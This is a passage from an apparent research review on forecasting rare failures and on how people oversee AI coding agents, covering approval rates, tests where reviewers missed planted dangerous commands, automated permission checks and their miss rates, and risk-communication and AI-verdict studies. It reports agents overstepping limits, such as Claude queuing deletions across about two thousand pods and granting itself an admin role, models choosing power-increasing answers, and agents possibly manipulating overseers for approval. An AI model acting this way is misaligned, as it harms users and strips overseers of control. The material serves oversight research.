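The engineer needs 60,000 clean runs, or five months, to support the agent's figure, because 3/*n* then equals 1 in 20,000. A single failure in that time would raise the limit to about 4.7/*n*, so she would need about 95,000 runs in total. To support a rate of 1 in 2 million, she would have to wait 41 years.

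The rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. A month of 12,000 runs without a failure shows only that the rate is probably below 1 in 4,000, and it may be far lower. Before Challenger, the shuttle had flown 24 times without the loss of a crew, and many people at NASA found that record reassuring. By the same rule, it showed only that the chance of a loss was probably below about 1 in 8. Supporting the managers' estimate of a 1 in 100,000 chance would have taken 300,000 safe flights, or more than 800 years of daily launches.

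The rule also fails if the runs aren't independent. Suppose the engineer's 60,000 runs consist of 600 different inputs, each repeated 100 times, and the tool always does the same thing with the same input. She has run only 600 distinct tests, so the limit is 1 in 200. Likewise, if the tool can fail only when it closes the accounts at the end of a month, then five months of runs contain only five tests of the dangerous case.

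Test conditions also have to resemble the conditions of use. Safe launches in warm weather are weak evidence that seals will hold in the cold. A change to the system can make its old record misleading too. Later in the shuttle programme, NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the fuel tank, to comply with a workplace-safety directive. Benjamin and colleagues report that debris strikes unexpectedly increased and the risk of losing a crew rose by about 80%. They also found that 28% of the first few launches of new rocket systems failed, compared with a long-run average of about 7%. When an agent updates a tool, the engineer should therefore start a new track record for it.

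When a failure is too rare to test for, analysts have to estimate its probability by multiplying the probabilities of the steps that lead to it. The estimate can be badly wrong when nobody has good data on those steps. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, describe two estimates of the chance that influenza research causes a pandemic. Both used the same simple model, a laboratory infection followed by a failure of containment, but they differed by more than seven orders of magnitude.

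Near misses are often more informative. Feynman argued that unless a failure is extremely unlikely, a reasonable number of trials will show problems before it happens. Hot gas had eroded the booster seals on earlier flights, in one case to a third of their radius. Tests suggested that a seal would fail only if it eroded by a full radius, so officials inferred a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that the seals weren't designed to erode at all, so any erosion was a warning.

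### Forecasting rare failures of language models

Developers have an unusual chance to measure near misses in language models, because they can give a model the same request thousands of times and count how often it misbehaves. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to predict failures that hadn't yet happened in testing. A typical test contains hundreds or thousands of requests, while a deployed model may receive billions.

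They start by measuring, for each test request, the probability that the model responds with the unwanted behaviour, such as instructions for making a dangerous chemical. A request may have a probability of 1 in 10,000 and look perfectly safe when someone tries it once. Jones and colleagues then look at how the probability for the riskiest request grows as the number of requests increases. They found that it tends to follow a power law:

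−log₁₀(*p*) = *c* × *n*^(−*d*)

Here *p* is the probability for the riskiest of *n* requests, and *c* and *d* are constants estimated from the ten riskiest requests in the test.

Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest of 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and the power law implies that it will shrink by another third with each further tenfold increase, to about 2.7 for 10,000 requests and 1.8 for 100,000. The developer has seen nothing worse than 1 in 10,000, but can expect 100,000 requests to include one that succeeds about once in 60 attempts.

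Jones and colleagues checked such forecasts against sets of up to 90,000 requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. Their forecasts for the riskiest request were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to forecast the result for 90,000. The forecasts underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the requests instead of only the riskiest ones.

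The average size of the log error was 1.7, or a factor of 50, so some misses must have been very large. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% were wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Many of the probabilities in this test were tiny because it measured the chance of one exact sentence. In a smaller and more realistic test, which counted any response containing a key piece of the instructions, the average log error was only 0.17.

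Many small risks can also add up even if no single request is dangerous. If 100,000 requests each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing the behaviour, the chance that at least one does is 63%. Jones and colleagues forecast this total risk too, with an average log error of 1.3 when they started from 1,000 requests.

They also tried the method on harmful choices by the model. They wrote 100,000 sets of instructions that gave a model different jobs and personalities, then asked it multiple-choice questions in which one answer would, for example, increase its power. The method's forecasts of how often a set of instructions would lead the model to choose such an answer had an average log error of 1.05, compared with 4.10 for the simpler method. An agent with real tools may behave differently from a model picking answers from a list.

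The method has some of the same limits as the rule of three. Jones and colleagues tested it on samples at most about a thousand times larger than the initial ones, and always drew both from the same source. Real attackers change their requests when the first ones fail, and users find new things to do with a model. Jones and colleagues suggest continuously measuring actual use, so that a developer can see the riskiest requests getting closer to success and update the forecast before one succeeds.

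## Approval records and field studies of people supervising coding agents

A coding agent typically shows its overseer a proposed command and waits for them to click "approve" or "deny". Few overseers have to write down a probability or a price. Records of these clicks come from people doing real engineering work, unlike experiments that use mock jurors or ask people to estimate country populations. But a click reveals much less than an estimate about what the person was thinking.

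### What users of Claude Code approve

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approved 97% of permission prompts. The figure was 93% in an earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. By contrast, users rejected 39% of plans, in which Claude describes what it intends to do before it starts.

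An approval rate alone can't show that people are careless. If 3 in every 100 prompts deserve a refusal, a perfect reviewer approves 97%, and so does someone who refuses three at random. Approval records also leave out much of what experienced users do. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*, summarising other research by Anthropic, reports that new users let Claude run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by their 750th session. Experienced users also interrupt Claude more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, so some of them have replaced approving each step with watching and stepping in.

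The contrast between plans and prompts might mean that people understand plans but not commands. But users also see far fewer plans, so they can give each one more attention. Rejecting a plan wastes little work, because Claude hasn't started. Once a user has approved a plan, there is also less to object to in the individual steps.

Many rejected plans probably weren't dangerous. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). 65% said they stepped in because an agent misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, but only 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

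Slight evidence suggests that attention matters too. Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Not Reading All of That*, watched four engineers use a coding agent for one small task. All four concentrated during planning, but their attention fell once the agent began producing code and text. Afterwards, none could say how many functions the finished script contained. A developer could separate attention from the other explanations by putting the same harmful step in a plan for some users and in a permission prompt for others.

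### A dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic also hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. An automated check, which Anthropic was about to make the default in place of most prompts, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

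| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed, so adding their review to the check would have helped very little.

Fatigue, low stakes and a failure to understand what the commands would do could all have led testers to approve dangerous commands. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue may explain some of that fall, but tiredness built up during the session can't be the main cause of the approvals, because testers approved about 83% of dangerous commands even early on. Some of the fall may also reflect which testers reached 50 prompts, since those who click quickly get through more prompts and may have been less careful from the start.

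The low stakes may have mattered more. Testers weren't working on their own code, and they could reasonably have assumed that a bad command in a test environment would destroy nothing of value. That assumption would have been correct, because nothing dangerous ever ran.

The study recorded only whether testers approved the command. Asking them immediately afterwards to describe its effect would have helped to separate the causes. A tester who hadn't noticed the command wasn't paying attention, while one who had noticed it but couldn't describe its effect lacked knowledge. A tester who could describe the effect correctly but had approved the command anyway probably thought the effect didn't matter.

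People did much better in Yan's (2026) study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* Its 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as reading the user's bank transactions, went beyond the task. Each prompt described the action in plain language, including any amount, data or recipient involved. Thirty-four participants decided on every action individually. They blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the task and allowed 94% of those it needed.

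The plain wording may have helped, but the task was also short, and more than a third of the prompts contained something to refuse. Someone who finds a problem every few prompts has good reason to keep looking, whereas Anthropic's testers met one dangerous command in a whole session.

Another 35 of Yan's participants began by setting a general rule for each of four types of action, and mostly chose "ask". They then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40% among participants who decided everything individually. Setting these seemingly cautious rules may have made people less cautious later, but the difference could have other causes, because Yan didn't assign all of them at random and the prompts they saw depended on their rules.

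Evidence from real use is harder to interpret. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. In 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check, the agent took an unrequested action at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database (one that real customers depend on). Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic also sells the product, though it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

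### The reach of a command

Even a careful reader might approve a dangerous command, because its text often doesn't show how much it will affect. Anthropic describes a long internal session in which Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (units of running software on a computing cluster) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. Commands like these can select their targets by a pattern, and the same pattern might match two pods one day and two thousand the next, so an overseer who understands every word could still misjudge the reach by a factor of a thousand.

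In another incident, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, but it chose an account role with full administrative control. Seeing a role's name helps an overseer only if they know what the role permits.

The automated check stopped both actions. Before a command that could discard unsaved work runs, the check receives both the command's text and the current status of the repository (the project's store of code), which shows what would be lost. Before a push, which sends code to another location, it also looks up whether the destination is public, private or trusted, because a push that is routine for a team's private repository could leak the company's code if it went to a public one.

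Anthropic strengthened the check mainly by giving it more of this context, along with rules about handling data. The share of simulated attacks it missed then fell from 12% to 7%. An overseer who sees only the command lacks this context, so the gap between 13.6% and 89% may be partly due to missing information.

The check has a different weakness. In an earlier test on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what users wanted, it missed 17%. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the check had correctly flagged the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. A user who asks an agent to "clean up" a set of changes may not want their history erased. The overseer knows best what she wants, and software can often look up how much a command will affect.

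*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In 31 of them, the approval prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a command that runs a setup script looks routine, but the script could contain anything. In 80 reports, the user had switched on automatic approval. People who post about these incidents aren't a random sample of users, so the numbers don't show how often ordinary prompts are uninformative.

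Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, draw on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory to argue that to oversee a system effectively, a person must understand it, see what it does, be able to control its actions and intervene in time. A permission prompt gives the overseer control at the right moment, but she may not know enough to use it.

### Judging requests by type instead of size

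Developers seem to judge which requests need more care mostly by the type of action. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 76.6% said they check requests more closely when an agent asks to write, delete or gain extra privileges. This rule is sensible for someone with no sense of scale, but it treats deleting one temporary file the same as deleting two thousand jobs.

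Just under half of respondents (47.7%) said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. People may also overrate how well they understand what agents do. In the survey, 73% said they fully understood it, but almost half of the interviewees, who had to explain themselves, described partial understanding or none.

Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't necessarily review its actions carefully. Wu and colleagues found that 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code often approved at least one type of action without close review. So did 67% of other developers, a difference that could be due to chance.

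Developers who had heard of security or privacy problems involving agents were more likely to often approve some type of action without close review (70%, compared with 43% of those who hadn't). The gap remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey can't show what caused the gap, but it gives no reason to expect that general warnings will make overseers more careful. Developers who inspected diffs, which show what a change adds and removes, did review some risky actions more closely, including destructive commands.

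### Developers' sense of their own speed

An overseer also needs some idea of how much time an agent saves her, since she may accept more cost and risk if she thinks it saves days. Her estimate can be badly wrong. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems. In the trial, 16 developers completed 246 tasks, with AI allowed on a random selection of them. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but it had increased their time by 19%.

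The developers thought tasks took 0.80 times as long with AI as without it, but they actually took 1.19 times as long. This is a small error on a logarithmic scale (−0.17, or a factor of about 1.5), but it was enough for the developers to mistake a slowdown for a speedup. They were judging their own working time, on projects they had known for five years on average. Familiarity may not have helped because a developer does each task only once, with or without AI, and never sees how long it would have taken the other way.

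The trial's measurement of AI is out of date. METR began another trial in August 2025 with newer tools (METR, 2026). Developers from the original trial took 18% less time on tasks with AI (confidence interval: 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). METR considers this weak evidence and probably an underestimate of the speedup, because people increasingly refused to take part if they had to do some tasks without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants also said they had held back tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI.

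The newer data offer weak evidence that developers may know where AI helps more, even if they misjudge how much. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a speedup of 12% on tasks that developers had predicted AI would shorten substantially, compared with 6% overall. This fits Brown and Siegler's distinction between knowing how things rank and knowing their size, but the difference between the two estimates is small and the data have the same selection problems.

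People's estimates also depend on the question. METR (2026) surveyed a separate group of 349 technical workers in early 2026, and the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI. When METR asked instead how much more valuable their work was, the median was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. Speed and value can differ because AI may speed up work that matters little, but respondents also gave different answers to two value questions that METR had designed to get equivalent answers.

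METR's own employees reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR leans towards the explanation that they knew about the 2025 trial and lowered their estimates accordingly. If so, a single reference fact changed their estimates, though they may have overcorrected.

### Predicting what a code change will affect

Software engineers have long tried to predict which parts of a program a new requirement will force them to change. *How Well Do Experienced Software Developers Predict Software Change* (Lindvall and Sandahl, 1998) compared such predictions with the actual changes and found that developers had named far too few parts. These predictions are easy to score because a project's history records every edit. But they don't cover which services may break when engineers change the code.

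Some companies now use models to predict the harm a code change might cause. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) describes one that estimates how likely a change is to cause an incident. It might, for example, flag 10% of changes and catch 60% of those that cause incidents. *DRS-OSS* (2025) describes an open-source tool. In a test set, the 30% of changes it rated riskiest included 86.4% of all the risky changes.

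Meta expresses the score as a percentile, which ranks a change against others but doesn't give the size of the risk. The table shows what being in the riskiest 10% would mean at two hypothetical companies, if the model caught 60% of the harmful changes at both.

| Changes that cause an incident | Risk of a flagged change | Risk of any other change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 167 | 1 in 2,250 |
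| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 16,700 | 1 in 225,000 |

Reviewers at both companies would see the same warning, although the risk is a hundred times higher at one than at the other. A reviewer who knows only that a change is in the riskiest tenth could easily assume it will probably cause an incident, which is wrong at both companies.

*A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026) argues that a score alone isn't enough. The tool it describes also gives reasons, such as the change being longer than 80% of others or its files having caused outages before. These comparisons give the reviewer some idea of what is normal. The tool also gives advice, such as adding another reviewer. The detection rates for Meta's model and DRS-OSS measure how well each ranks changes, not whether reviewers make better decisions when they see the scores.

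### Predicting token bills

The cost of running an agent is a better test of people's sense of scale, because the bill arrives soon after the job ends. Providers charge by the token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes. An agent calls the model many times, and as Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *TokenCast*, explain, each call usually rereads what earlier calls left behind. Suppose the first call reads 10,000 tokens and every call adds 2,000 to what the next one reads. Over *n* calls, the model reads

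10,000 × *n* + 2,000 × *n*(*n* − 1)/2

tokens. That is 580,000 for 20 calls and 1.96 million for 40, so a job with twice as many steps uses more than three times as many tokens. Anyone who assumes that the total grows in proportion to the number of steps will underestimate long jobs.

In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 500 real software problems, four times each. On average, the agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a typical chatbot conversation about code. An overseer used to chatbot bills could therefore misjudge an agent's bill by a factor of about 1,000.

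Knowing how hard a task is for a person doesn't help much in predicting token use either. Experts had estimated how long each problem would take a human developer, and these estimates had a rank correlation of only 0.32 with the tokens used. Of the problems they thought would take under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average problem they put at over an hour. The experts weren't trying to predict token use, so this doesn't show that their time estimates were wrong.

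Agents can't reliably supply the missing usage figure. When Bai and colleagues had models inspect a problem and forecast their own usage, the correlation between forecast and actual usage never exceeded 0.39, and every model tended to guess too low. Forecasts of how much a model would read stayed within a narrow range even when the true amounts reached millions, much like people's estimates of unfamiliar quantities. Two of the models spent more than twice as much on the forecast as on the job. Newer models may do better, since the correlation improved with each generation of Claude Sonnet.

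Token use is hard to predict partly because it varies between runs of the same job. Across four runs on the same problem, the highest token count was typically about twice the lowest, and could be as much as 30 times the lowest. A range is therefore a better forecast than a single figure, but agents' ranges are too narrow. Ouyang and colleagues asked agents, before they started work, for ranges that would contain the true total 90% of the time, and found that the ranges did so only 52.7% of the time. Ranges from TokenCast, forecasting software trained on past runs, contained it 82% of the time.

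Forecasts of token use improve once a job is under way. On one set of software problems, TokenCast's average error fell from 144,000 tokens at the start to 80,000 when it forecast the remaining usage during the run. Some of that improvement is automatic, because there is less left to forecast, but TokenCast's advantage over the best rival method also grew, from 5% to 30%. An overseer who approves a long job in stages can therefore use much better forecasts than one who approves a single estimate at the start.

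### Energy estimates without an agreed answer

Estimates of energy use are harder to score. *From Perception to Action* (2026) reports a survey of 77 people, mostly regular or advanced chatbot users. About 52% said they were well aware of how much energy language models use, yet 88.3% misestimated it.

But the survey's correct answers are in doubt. The survey assumed that a ChatGPT prompt uses 0.30 to 0.40 watt-hours and a Google search about 0.04, a ratio of roughly nine. *How Hungry is AI?* (2025) gives 0.42 watt-hours for a short GPT-4o query and 0.30 for a search, a ratio of 1.4. Someone who answered "slightly more than a search" would be right according to one source but not the other. According to *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (2025), public figures for energy per query differ by more than a factor of ten, partly because estimates from small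 test set-ups tend to be too high for services that handle many queries at once.

### No true magnitude for each decision

Unlike the token studies, approval records don't include a true figure to compare with each judgment. Anthropic's data show that a user approved a command, but not how many files, machines or dollars she expected it to affect, or how many it did affect. Calculating a log error requires both numbers. Without them, the records can't show whether an overseer misjudged the size of a request or judged it correctly and accepted it.

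Refusals make the problem worse, because a command that never runs leaves no record of what it would have done. People may also overlook the effects of commands they approve. Among Zhong and colleagues' reports where it was clear what the user had noticed, the user discovered the harm only later in 10% and remained unaware of it in 8%. The true share of unnoticed harm is probably higher, since people rarely report harm they haven't noticed.

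An organisation could collect the missing figures for a sample of requests. Before deciding on each request, the overseer would estimate one number, such as how many files a command will delete. The organisation would then run the command on an isolated copy of the system, even if she rejected it, and record the actual number. Estimating would probably make her read more carefully than usual, so other overseers should judge the same requests without giving estimates, for comparison.

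## Trials of aids that inform a decision without recommending one

Doctors often have to explain an unfamiliar risk to a patient who will then decide what to do. A man deciding whether to be screened for prostate cancer may have no feel for a 1 in 1,000 chance, and only he can say how many false alarms he would accept for a lower chance of dying. Patient decision aids, such as leaflets, videos and websites, are meant to give him the facts without recommending a choice. An AI agent that asks an engineer to approve a test has much the same task, but its training may have rewarded it for getting approvals.

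### Patient decision aids

A decision aid sets out the options, gives evidence about their benefits and harms, and helps people work out which of these matter to them. The Cochrane review *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (Stacey and colleagues, 2024) combined 209 randomised trials involving 107,698 participants. The trials compared the aids with usual care for 71 decisions, such as whether to have a joint replaced.

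| Outcome | Effect of the aids | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, out of 100 | 11.9 points higher | 107 |
| Share of people with an accurate idea of the risks | 1.94 times as high | 25 |
| Share whose choice was informed and fitted their values | 1.75 times as high | 21 |
| Feeling uninformed, out of 100 | 10.0 points lower | 58 |
| Share who left the decision to the clinician | 0.72 times as high | 21 |
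| Regret | no clear difference | 22 |

The result on risk is the most relevant to an overseer with no sense of scale. At that ratio, if 30 in 100 patients would have an accurate idea of the risks without an aid, about 58 in 100 would have one with an aid. The gain in knowledge is less surprising, since an aid teaches much of what the tests cover. Stacey and colleagues are less confident in the result on values than in the others, and most of the trials didn't report clearly whether participants and staff knew who had received an aid.

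Stacey and colleagues treated people's actual choices as a secondary outcome, and their summary gives no overall effect on them. An average over 71 decisions would mean little, because accurate information could lead some people to start a drug and others to refuse an operation. For the same reason, a rise or fall in operations doesn't show whether an aid worked.

Aids made consultations 1.5 minutes longer when clinicians used them with the patient, and made no clear difference to length when patients used them beforehand. If an aid added 1.5 minutes to each permission prompt, a reviewer who handles 100 prompts a day would spend an extra two and a half hours on them. These aids are therefore better suited to reviewing an agent's plan or a large change than to reviewing every command.

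### What balance requires

An aid can be accurate and still favour one option. The International Patient Decision Aid Standards, which researchers and clinicians developed to judge the quality of aids, therefore include rules for balance. *Balancing the presentation of information and options in patient decision aids* (Abhyankar, Volk and colleagues, 2013) and *Providing information about options in patient decision aids* (Feldman-Stewart, O’Brien and colleagues, 2013) cover this part of the standards. Three of the rules directly concern scale.

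An aid should give every probability with the same denominator and over the same period. Suppose that over ten years, screening cuts deaths from a cancer from 5 to 4 in 1,000 people and gives 100 in 1,000 a false alarm. A leaflet could truthfully state that screening prevents 20% of deaths from the cancer and causes false alarms in 10% of people, which makes the benefit look twice as large as the harm. With a common denominator, readers can see that for every 1,000 people screened, 1 avoids dying from the cancer and 100 have a false alarm. Many would still choose screening, because they would accept far more than 100 false alarms to prevent one death.

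An aid should also describe the harms and benefits of each option, and state the same chance as both a loss and a gain, as in "4 in 1,000 die and 996 survive".

The remaining rule is to describe every option in equal detail, including doing nothing. Approval requests usually break it. The engineer's message gives the new tool's failure rate but not the current tool's, so she can't tell whether refusing the update would be the cautious choice. If the current tool fails once in 10,000 runs, keeping it means about 15 failures a year instead of 7.

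The rules govern how an aid presents facts more than which facts it includes. An agent could follow all three rules and still leave out a cheaper option, or choose a period so short that neither tool appears to fail.

### Setting one risk beside another

Patients usually compare options for the same illness, whereas companies have often compared their own risks with unrelated ones. Specialists in risk communication have argued for decades about whether the companies' comparisons inform or pressure people.

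The Chemical Manufacturers Association published *Risk Communication, Risk Statistics, and Risk Comparisons* (Covello, Sandman and Slovic, 1988) as a manual for plant managers who had to explain chemical risks to their neighbours. Covello, Sandman and Slovic warned managers against telling people at a public meeting that a chemical was less dangerous than their drive there. Listeners would also take this to mean that anyone who accepts the risk of driving has lost the right to object to the chemical. Sandman later wrote that the association had mainly wanted the appendices of comparison tables, and that he and his co-authors had written the rest to soften them.

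The manual's chapter *Purposes for Providing Risk Comparisons* ranks comparisons by how likely people are to find them relevant and not feel manipulated. The right-hand column of this table applies the ranks to the engineer's update, using invented figures.

| Rank | Type of comparison | Example for the update |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | The same risk at another time, against a standard, or as others estimate it | The current version fails twice as often |
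| 2 | Acting or not acting, other solutions, or the same risk elsewhere | Another team's tool fails four times as often |
| 3 | Average against peak risk, or one source against all sources of the same harm | The tool would cause 1% of our outages |
| 4 | Risk against cost or benefit, or other risks from the same source | Halving the failure rate would cost $50,000 |
| 5 (worst) | Unrelated risks | A failure is less likely than a power cut |

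The manual based its ranking on experience rather than experiments. *What Do We Know About Making Risk Comparisons?* (Roth, Morgan and colleagues, 1990) tested the ranking by asking four diverse groups to judge 14 statements that the manual offered as examples, and found no correlation between their judgments and the ranking.

In their reply, *What Should We Know about Making Risk Comparisons?*, Slovic, Kraus and Covello (1990) pointed out that Roth and colleagues had used only one scenario, a plant manager speaking to a worried community in a calm setting. Slovic and Covello had helped write the manual, and they were surprised by how well people rated the comparison of unrelated risks. They suggested that people rated it well because it included a statement that its only purpose was to put the risk in context.

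The reply also reported an experiment in which 117 people acted as jurors. In their case, a company had supplied asbestos insulation to a school, and jurors learned that three years at the school added 0.23 deaths per million students. Some also saw a table of larger risks, including 11 deaths per million from eating peanut butter every day and 88,000 from smoking. An expert for the company explained the table and said he would let his own family attend the school. A third group also read a critique by the school's expert, who argued that accepting one risk doesn't oblige anyone to accept a smaller one, especially on behalf of children who have no choice.

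| What jurors saw | Jurors | Average perceived risk, 1 to 7 | Found the company guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos risk only | 30 | 3.53 | 54% |
| Comparisons and the company's expert | 27 | 2.48 | 30% |
| Comparisons and both experts | 60 | 3.53 | 52% |

The company's side combined a comparison with a recommendation, so the fall from 54% to 30% doesn't isolate the effect of the comparison. The first group, however, saw the table after giving their verdicts, apparently without the expert's opinion. Their average rating of the risk fell from 3.53 to 2.13, but the share who found the company guilty fell only from 54% to 45%. The table may therefore have changed how large the risk seemed much more than whether people thought it reasonable. People may also have been reluctant to reverse a verdict they had just given, and all the groups were small.

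Every risk in the company's table was larger than the asbestos risk. A handout from the American Industrial Hygiene Association (2004) recommends comparing a risk with both a larger and a smaller one, and admitting both where it is worse and where it is better. According to the handout, such comparisons feel like attempts to inform people's judgment rather than coerce it.

Little evidence supports the manual's ranking, but Roth and colleagues measured only which statements people found acceptable. Those statements may not be the ones that inform people best, as in Hullman and colleagues' experiment. The argument about driving to the meeting doesn't depend on the ranking. An agent that compares its update with a power cut implies that the engineer should accept the update, although that is her decision to make.

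### Evidence or a verdict from an AI

An AI assistant can share its findings without sharing its conclusion. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters. Participants checked whether sentences written by Google's model Gemini were accurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim, gave a verdict and stated its confidence.

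Separate groups, averaging 72 people each, saw different parts of this output. Jain and colleagues analysed the 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 62% or lower. The AI was right about 60.5% of them.

| What people saw | Their accuracy when the AI was right | Their accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
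| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% |

The 45% is estimated from that group's overall accuracy of 69.8%. Evidence alone helped people when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts helped more when it was right, but did so much harm when it was wrong that people were hardly more accurate overall than those without help. Adding the AI's confidence didn't solve the problem, even though the confidence figures were fairly accurate.

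People relied too much on the verdicts despite several warnings that the AI could be wrong. Paying for accuracy didn't help either. Another group saw two outputs that argued for opposite verdicts. The AI's mistakes didn't mislead this group, but they were no more accurate than people without help. They had twice as much text to read as any other group and may have ignored it.

These figures suggest that there is almost no range of AI accuracy in which showing a person the verdict is the best choice. If people's accuracy in each column stayed the same on other sentences, evidence alone would be better whenever the AI is right less than about 74% of the time. Above about 76%, the AI's own answers would be more accurate than those of a person with either kind of help. The calculation is rough, because people would probably do better on sentences that the AI finds easy. It also concerns questions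 of fact, where an organisation could simply use the AI's answer, which it can't do when deciding whether to approve the AI's own request.

Practice changed the results. In a later round with the same pool of participants, people without help judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly, up from 75.1%. Evidence no longer significantly helped participants on the difficult sentences, and the full output with verdicts and confidence made them less accurate.

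An aid can also avoid recommending a single answer by showing several. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed people an AI's two most likely answers to questions on which it had little confidence. Human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's 37.7%. Most of the gain came on questions where one of the AI's two answers was right.

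In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) showed people up to three possible answers in random order, each with a short rationale and no confidence score. They collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on tasks such as spotting deception and unsafe plans by AI agents. When the AI's answer was wrong, groups of three people were right 36.7% of the time without help and 20.6% with it. When the list included the correct answer but the AI preferred another, people rarely recognised the correct one, even though they couldn't see which answer the AI preferred. In one set of questions about deception, they chose the correct alternative 11% of the time.

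With the AI's help, people were also less cautious about agents' plans. They correctly identified 89.7% of detailed unsafe plans without the AI's answers and 81.2% with them, while their accuracy on safe plans rose. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparisons don't establish cause. Still, the results give an organisation reason to doubt that a list of options is neutral when an AI writes all the options and the arguments for them.

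### Help for forecasters

A number from an AI may come close to a verdict, since a cost estimate can decide whether an overseer approves a job. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when the numbers are bad. They asked 991 people to forecast six quantities, such as how many refugees and migrants would reach Europe across the Mediterranean in December 2023.

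Some participants could consult a version of GPT-4 instructed to follow the habits of the best forecasters. Others had the same model instructed to be overconfident and neglect base rates. The control group had a weaker model that gave no forecasts.

Compared with the control group, error was 24% lower with the good assistant and 28% lower with the bad one. The difference between the two assistants could be due to chance. Yet the bad assistant's own forecasts were much worse. When the researchers asked it directly, its figure for Mediterranean arrivals was almost six times too high, while the good assistant's was 20% too high. Perhaps people ignored the bad assistant's most extreme numbers, or benefited from talking the questions through. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes that the trial doesn't isolate the reason for the gain.

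One question, which asked for Bitcoin's hash rate, had a large effect on the result. The hash rate measures the computing power behind the currency, and few people have any feel for it. The median forecast was 100,000 times higher in the group with the bad assistant than in the group with the good one, and much closer to the truth. The good assistant's own figure was about half the true value, so it didn't directly cause its group's low median. Schoenegger and colleagues suspect that many people confused the hash rate with Bitcoin's price. Without this question, the good assistant reduced error by 41% and the bad one by 29%.

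The trial provides little evidence about errors of several orders of magnitude, because it scored the absolute difference between forecast and outcome. On that measure, a forecast ten times too low scores almost the same as one 100,000 times too low. A reviewer could make either mistake about an unfamiliar bill, and an organisation would want to know whether an assistant prevents the larger one.

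Relying on an AI's estimate may be wiser now than it was in 2023. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, notes that AI has been outperforming people at forecasting geopolitical events. But asking a second model may not be much of a check on the first. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found that the errors of three models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.77 across 568 forecasting questions. Those models were older and less accurate than today's.

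### Conversations designed to persuade

The assistants in these trials were meant to help, even when they gave bad advice. In other experiments, researchers instruct a model to change people's minds, which shows what an agent could do if its training rewarded it for getting approvals.

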